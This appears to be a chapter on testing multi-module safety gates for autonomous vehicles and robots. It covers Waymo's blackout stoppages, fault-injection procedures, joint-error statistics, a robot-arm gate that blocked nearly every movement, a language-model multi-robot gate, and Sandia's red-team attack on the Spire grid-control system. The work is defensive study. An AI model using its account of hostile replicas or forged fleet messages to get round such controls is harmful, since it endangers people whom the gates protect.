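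- At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars remained at dark intersections while they waited.
- At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service.

Waymo's account shows that the surge in requests caused some of the stoppages, but not how many. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic driving by other people. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually continued by itself.

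Waymo had first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It gave the same explanation at a city hearing in March. That is not independent confirmation, but the explanation is credible because Waymo had little reason to invent a weakness in its own operations.

There were other possible causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. Smith suggested that cars might have lost contact with remote staff or rejected their advice, or that the queue might have been badly managed. Waymo's accounts don't mention lost contact or rejected advice. The trouble started late, which fits a backlog, but poor mobile coverage could still have delayed some answers.

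Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one assistant for about 43 cars, which may be enough when requests for help arrive at different times, but a power cut makes many cars send them at once.

A small yard can have the same problem. Suppose one supervisor answers requests from 20 trucks and takes 30 seconds for each. If each truck asks once every 20 minutes of driving, the supervisor is busy about half the time and a truck waits about a minute. If snow hides the lane markings and each truck asks every five minutes, the supervisor cannot keep up. Each truck then waits about five minutes for every five minutes it drives, so about half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

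In San Francisco, the delays affected emergency services. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. One spent 53 minutes on hold on its hotline for first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

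Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. A Waymo representative quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) said that cars would then not need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

A fleet-wide message that lets cars stop asking for confirmation removes an approval when staff are overloaded. This is still easier to justify than lowering the approval threshold after a timeout, because the message gives the cars new information about why the lights are dark. The message is also a possible common cause of failure, since a false or forged one could make many cars stop asking for confirmation at once. It should therefore need more than one approval itself.

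The change also addresses only one cause of mass stoppages. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. A more general remedy is to limit how long a vehicle can wait in a dangerous place. The yard truck could ask for help only where it has an approved path to a nearby parking bay, and drive slowly to the bay if nobody answers within 30 seconds. Both checkers would have to keep approving the movement, and the collision checker could still stop it.

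## Testing the gate and judging the results

The yard truck's design assumes certain error rates, delays and a degree of independence between modules, and testers have to check all these assumptions. They also have to break the modules deliberately, because ordinary driving would rarely produce the faults the gate is meant to handle.

### A test procedure

The designer should first write down what the gate ought to do in each test, so that nobody can explain away a bad result later. The tests then go from simple faults to shared ones:

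1. Run the same jobs with all modules working, first without the gate and then with it.
2. Make each module in turn silent, erratic and hostile. With three modules, this takes nine tests.
3. Repeat this with pairs of modules. There are three pairs and nine combinations of faults for each, or 27 tests.
4. Corrupt the inputs that modules share, for example by covering a camera, loading an old map, stopping a clock or lowering the supply voltage.
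5. Make the voter stick on "release", stick on "block", crash, and restart while a command is waiting.

Each test needs both safe and dangerous commands. Testers should send the dangerous ones to the gate themselves, since a good planner may propose too few to test it properly.

Some tests of the truck should end badly:

| Fault | Command | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile planner | Drive at a worker | The collision checker refuses and the truck stops |
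| Silent route-and-authority checker | Drive along a clear, authorised path | The truck stops needlessly |
| Hostile collision checker | Drive at a worker | The gate releases the command |
| Hostile route-and-authority checker | Drive to the wrong door | The gate releases the command |
| One of two voters stuck on "release" | Drive at a worker | The other voter cuts drive power |

The third and fourth results are known limits of a gate with one checker for each kind of danger. The tests should still confirm them so that the yard's operators know which modules to protect most carefully.

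Tests should include erratic faults of different sizes. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a program that restores a robot's previous software when its performance drops by more than 15%. They damaged the robot's learned skills by adding random noise to the skills' parameters. The program never reacted to noise of up to 0.2 standard deviations, because the resulting drop was too small. It reacted in five of 12 trials at 0.35 and in 11 of 12 at 0.5. Testing only the highest noise level would have missed the range of damage that the program lets through.

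For every test, the testers should record:

- dangerous acceptances, as a share of dangerous commands
- false refusals, as a share of safe commands
- work completed, such as trailers moved per hour
- the 99th-percentile delay, which 99% of decisions do not exceed, and the worst delay

The worst delay matters because 360 of the truck's decisions each hour can be slower than the 99th percentile.

The substation tests by Bommareddy and colleagues are a good model for measuring delay. Two of four relays had to agree before a breaker acted. A hostile relay sent an unusable vote and briefly flooded the others with messages during every action. In the hardest tests, another relay was absent for the full 24 hours, although a real restart takes only seconds. The table gives the slowest of a million actions in each condition, for two ways of counting votes. The delay limit was 4.167 ms.

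| Condition | Breaker counts separate signatures | Relays first combine their votes |
|---|---|---|
| All four relays working | 1.7 ms | 2.8 ms |
| One silent | 2.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| One hostile | 2.7 ms | 3.3 ms |
| One silent, another absent | 2.9 ms | 5.0 ms (4 actions late) |
| One hostile, another absent | 2.9 ms | 5.0 ms (2 actions late) |

These tests measured only delay. They did not include any attempt by the hostile relay to open the breaker wrongly, and the claim that it could not do so alone depends on a proof.

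### Measuring dependence

To find out whether two modules make mistakes together, testers can run both on the same cases and compare their joint errors with the product of their separate error rates. The most important pair in the truck is the planner and the collision checker, since both have to notice a worker. Suppose testers collect 10,000 scenes with a worker in the truck's path and give each module the data from its own sensors. People, not the modules, decide the correct answers. The invented results are:

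| | Checker notices the worker | Checker misses the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Planner notices the worker | 9,812 | 88 |
| Planner misses the worker | 88 | 12 |

Each module misses 100 of the 10,000 workers, or 1%. If the errors were independent, both modules would miss the same worker about once, because 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. Instead, both miss the same worker 12 times, so the gate would accept 0.12% of these dangerous commands instead of 0.01%. Rearranging the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives a correlation of (0.0012 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.0099, or 0.11.

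Twelve errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the expected number is about 6 to 21, but even 6 is well above 1. A smaller test could have missed the problem, because in 1,000 scenes the same two modules would have about a 30% chance of making no joint errors.

Modules whose errors are independent in each kind of weather can still fail together more often overall than the product of their average miss rates. Suppose half the scenes are clear and half are foggy, and each module misses 0.1% of workers in clear weather and 1.9% in fog, which still averages 1%. If errors are independent within each half, the joint rate is (0.001² + 0.019²) ÷ 2, or 0.000181, almost twice the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the average rates. During a foggy week it would be 0.000361. Testers should therefore calculate the joint rate both overall and for each condition.

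Testers need a separate set of safe scenes to measure false refusals. When three or more modules guard against the same danger, testers should also count how often all of them fail together.

### What a clean record proves

A gate that passes every test may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

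(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is called the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 109 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The 109 unauthorised actions that AuthGuard-R rejected are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 2.8%, and the ten collision-free runs with a tampered worker in Guarded Swarms with one as high as 26%. A tester would need to send about 10,000 dangerous commands, with none accepted, to support the calculated rate of 0.000298 for dangerous commands accepted by a 2-of-3 gate. One failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*.

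The trials have to be independent, and many are not. He and Yu's 600 runs of their diverse quorum, for example, covered only 120 different scenarios. Qin and colleagues had the same problem when they put 12 damaged versions of a robot's software into four training runs, three in each. The program that restores old software caught all three versions in three runs and none in the fourth, so they concluded that they had four observations instead of 12. A second program, which tests new software before release, rejected all 12 versions. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 22% if those trials were independent, but it is 53% with four observations.

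The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. An attacker will look for the cases in which the gate is weakest, so the failure rate under attack could be far higher. A software update can change the rate too, so earlier trials without failures may be weak evidence about the new version.

### Gates that look safe because the machine hardly moves

A gate can achieve a perfect safety record by refusing every command. Qin and colleagues found that their gate for a simulated robot arm came close to doing this. It used fixed rules rather than a vote, but a quorum gate could fail in the same way.

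Each of six tasks was run for 50 episodes with the gate and 50 without it, and unsafe movements were injected in bursts. A violation meant leaving the workspace, entering a forbidden zone or pressing too hard.

| Task | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Actions that the gate replaced with no movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% |
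| Stack blocks | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% |
| Sort several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% |

Violations fell by 98% to 100% on the five single-arm tasks, but the robot completed no task with the gate on. The forbidden zone was in the middle of the workspace. It extended 5 cm from the centre in each direction, and the software added an 8 cm safety margin. Whenever the arm entered the zone or its margin, the gate cancelled its whole movement, including any movement away from the zone.

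An earlier version had a second fault. The gate never received the arm's position and used zero coordinates instead. Those coordinates were inside the forbidden zone, so the gate blocked every action. The test program counted blocked actions and violations but not completed tasks, so the result looked excellent.

The zero success rates are weak evidence that the gate prevented the robot from completing tasks. Four of the tasks used untrained controllers that moved at random, and the trained controller for stacking blocks never succeeded even without the gate. Only the two-arm task had any success without the gate, in one episode out of 50 (2%). The cancelled movements are much stronger evidence that the gate had paralysed the robot.

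Two simple checks would have exposed the faults. Testers could send the gate a movement known to be safe and confirm that it approves, and they could compare the position the gate receives with the one the robot reports. Testers should also check what the gate monitors. In the two-arm task, the gate monitored only the first arm, so it missed most violations by the second. Similarly, a collision checker in the yard that monitored only the truck's cab could miss the trailer swinging towards someone.

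Approval rates from a real multi-robot system are harder to interpret. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) used a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. A vision-language model described the scene, and a language model proposed an action for each robot. A central program then calculated everywhere the robot could be during the next 1.5 seconds. It approved the movement only if that area avoided obstacles and the other robot and stayed within a corridor known to be passable.

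| Scene | Decisions | Approved | Rated "safe" by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a clear path | 720 | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| Stairwell | 361 | 0% | 48.5% |
| Corridor with a pedestrian | 421 | 47.7% | 78.9% |
| Following a person closely | 451 | 37.9% | 18.8% |

The gate refused every movement at the stairwell, as intended. Only the corridor check rejected the movements. A check for obstacles alone would have let the robot approach the stairs, because there was no obstacle to hit.

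In at least 258 of the 720 office decisions, the gate blocked movement although the system rated the situation safe. That could mean a false-refusal rate of about 39% among safe decisions. However, the system also rated almost half of the stairwell decisions safe, so its rating is a poor substitute for the correct answer. When the robot followed a person, the gate approved at least 29 movements while the rating was "unsafe", but these may have been sensible manoeuvres around the person. Calculating the rates of false refusals and false approvals would require a human to judge each decision.

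All 1,953 decisions also came from only 65 seconds of operation, and 98.4% of them were the same as the one before, so the 361 refusals at the stairwell are closer to one trial than to 361 independent ones. Dwedar and colleagues estimated a delay of about 1.2 seconds for a full decision but did not measure it. They planned but did not run tests with parts of the system removed, and they did not report how many trips the robots completed.

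### An outside attack on Spire

Testers can only test for faults they think of, so people outside the design team also need to attack the gate. In *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*, Babay, Schultz and colleagues (2019) describe such an exercise on Spire, a power-grid control system they had built to withstand intrusions. In April 2017, a Sandia National Laboratories team with the skills of a state-backed group attacked Spire at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Spire had four replicas of its central control server and could tolerate the compromise of one. It operated simulated circuit breakers through one real controller and ten simulated ones.

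The Sandia team first attacked a commercial control system that followed recommended security practice. They started from the office network and within hours took control of the device that operated the breakers. They then attacked Spire from the same position. After a couple of hours they still couldn't see any of the system, and they asked for direct access to its control network. Two days of attacks on that network also failed.

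On the third day, Babay and colleagues gave the attackers limited and later complete control of one replica, along with Spire's source code. The attackers shut off the replica's communications and ran altered software on it, but the system kept working.

Much of this success came from ordinary security measures:

- fixed network addresses
- encrypted messages
- a separate network for the replicas
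- an up-to-date operating system
- a direct cable to the real controller

The attackers spent most of their time on the network software even after they had a replica, so the exercise is only weak evidence about hostile votes. They never controlled two replicas, which would have exceeded Spire's limit.

Some defences failed. The other replicas accepted an altered program as a valid member of the network, although the change affected a function that Spire had switched off. Readable settings and debugging information left in the program also helped the attackers. Babay and colleagues say the attackers might have caused damage with more time.

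In 2022, Sandia attacked the substation version in a setup with relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy, according to the Johns Hopkins DSN Lab's *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems*. Bommareddy and colleagues call that exercise successful but do not describe the attacks. The accounts of both exercises come from people who built the system.

A similar exercise on the yard truck should give the attackers control of one checker at the start, so they can spend their time on false votes, old approvals and badly timed refusals instead of breaking into the network.

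### What the safety standards require

Safety standards cover redundant channels in detail, but mainly as protection against breakdowns and design mistakes. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, sets reliability requirements for a robot's safety functions. Designers usually meet these with the methods of ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023. They often choose its Category 3, which requires that no single fault disable the safety function. Category 4 extends this to a build-up of undetected faults. Both categories require protection against common-cause failure, and a design must score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures such as separate wiring, different technologies and overvoltage protection.

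The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Its second edition dates from 2018, and a third has been in preparation. A designer can divide a requirement at the strictest level, ASIL D, between two channels that each meet a lower level, but only after an analysis shows that the channels are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software would not normally qualify. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a planner misreading an unusual scene.

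None of these standards requires redundant channels to remain safe when an attacker controls one of them. The 2025 robot standard does include cybersecurity where it affects safety. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, requires vehicle makers to assess and manage the risk of attack, but it leaves the choice of technical defence to them and does not require a quorum.

A two-channel emergency stop that meets Category 3 may still work with one hostile channel, because the other channel can cut the power on its own. But the checklist score provides little evidence about whether one attacker could take over both channels. A builder who claims that a gate tolerates a compromised module therefore needs evidence from adversarial tests as well as a certificate.
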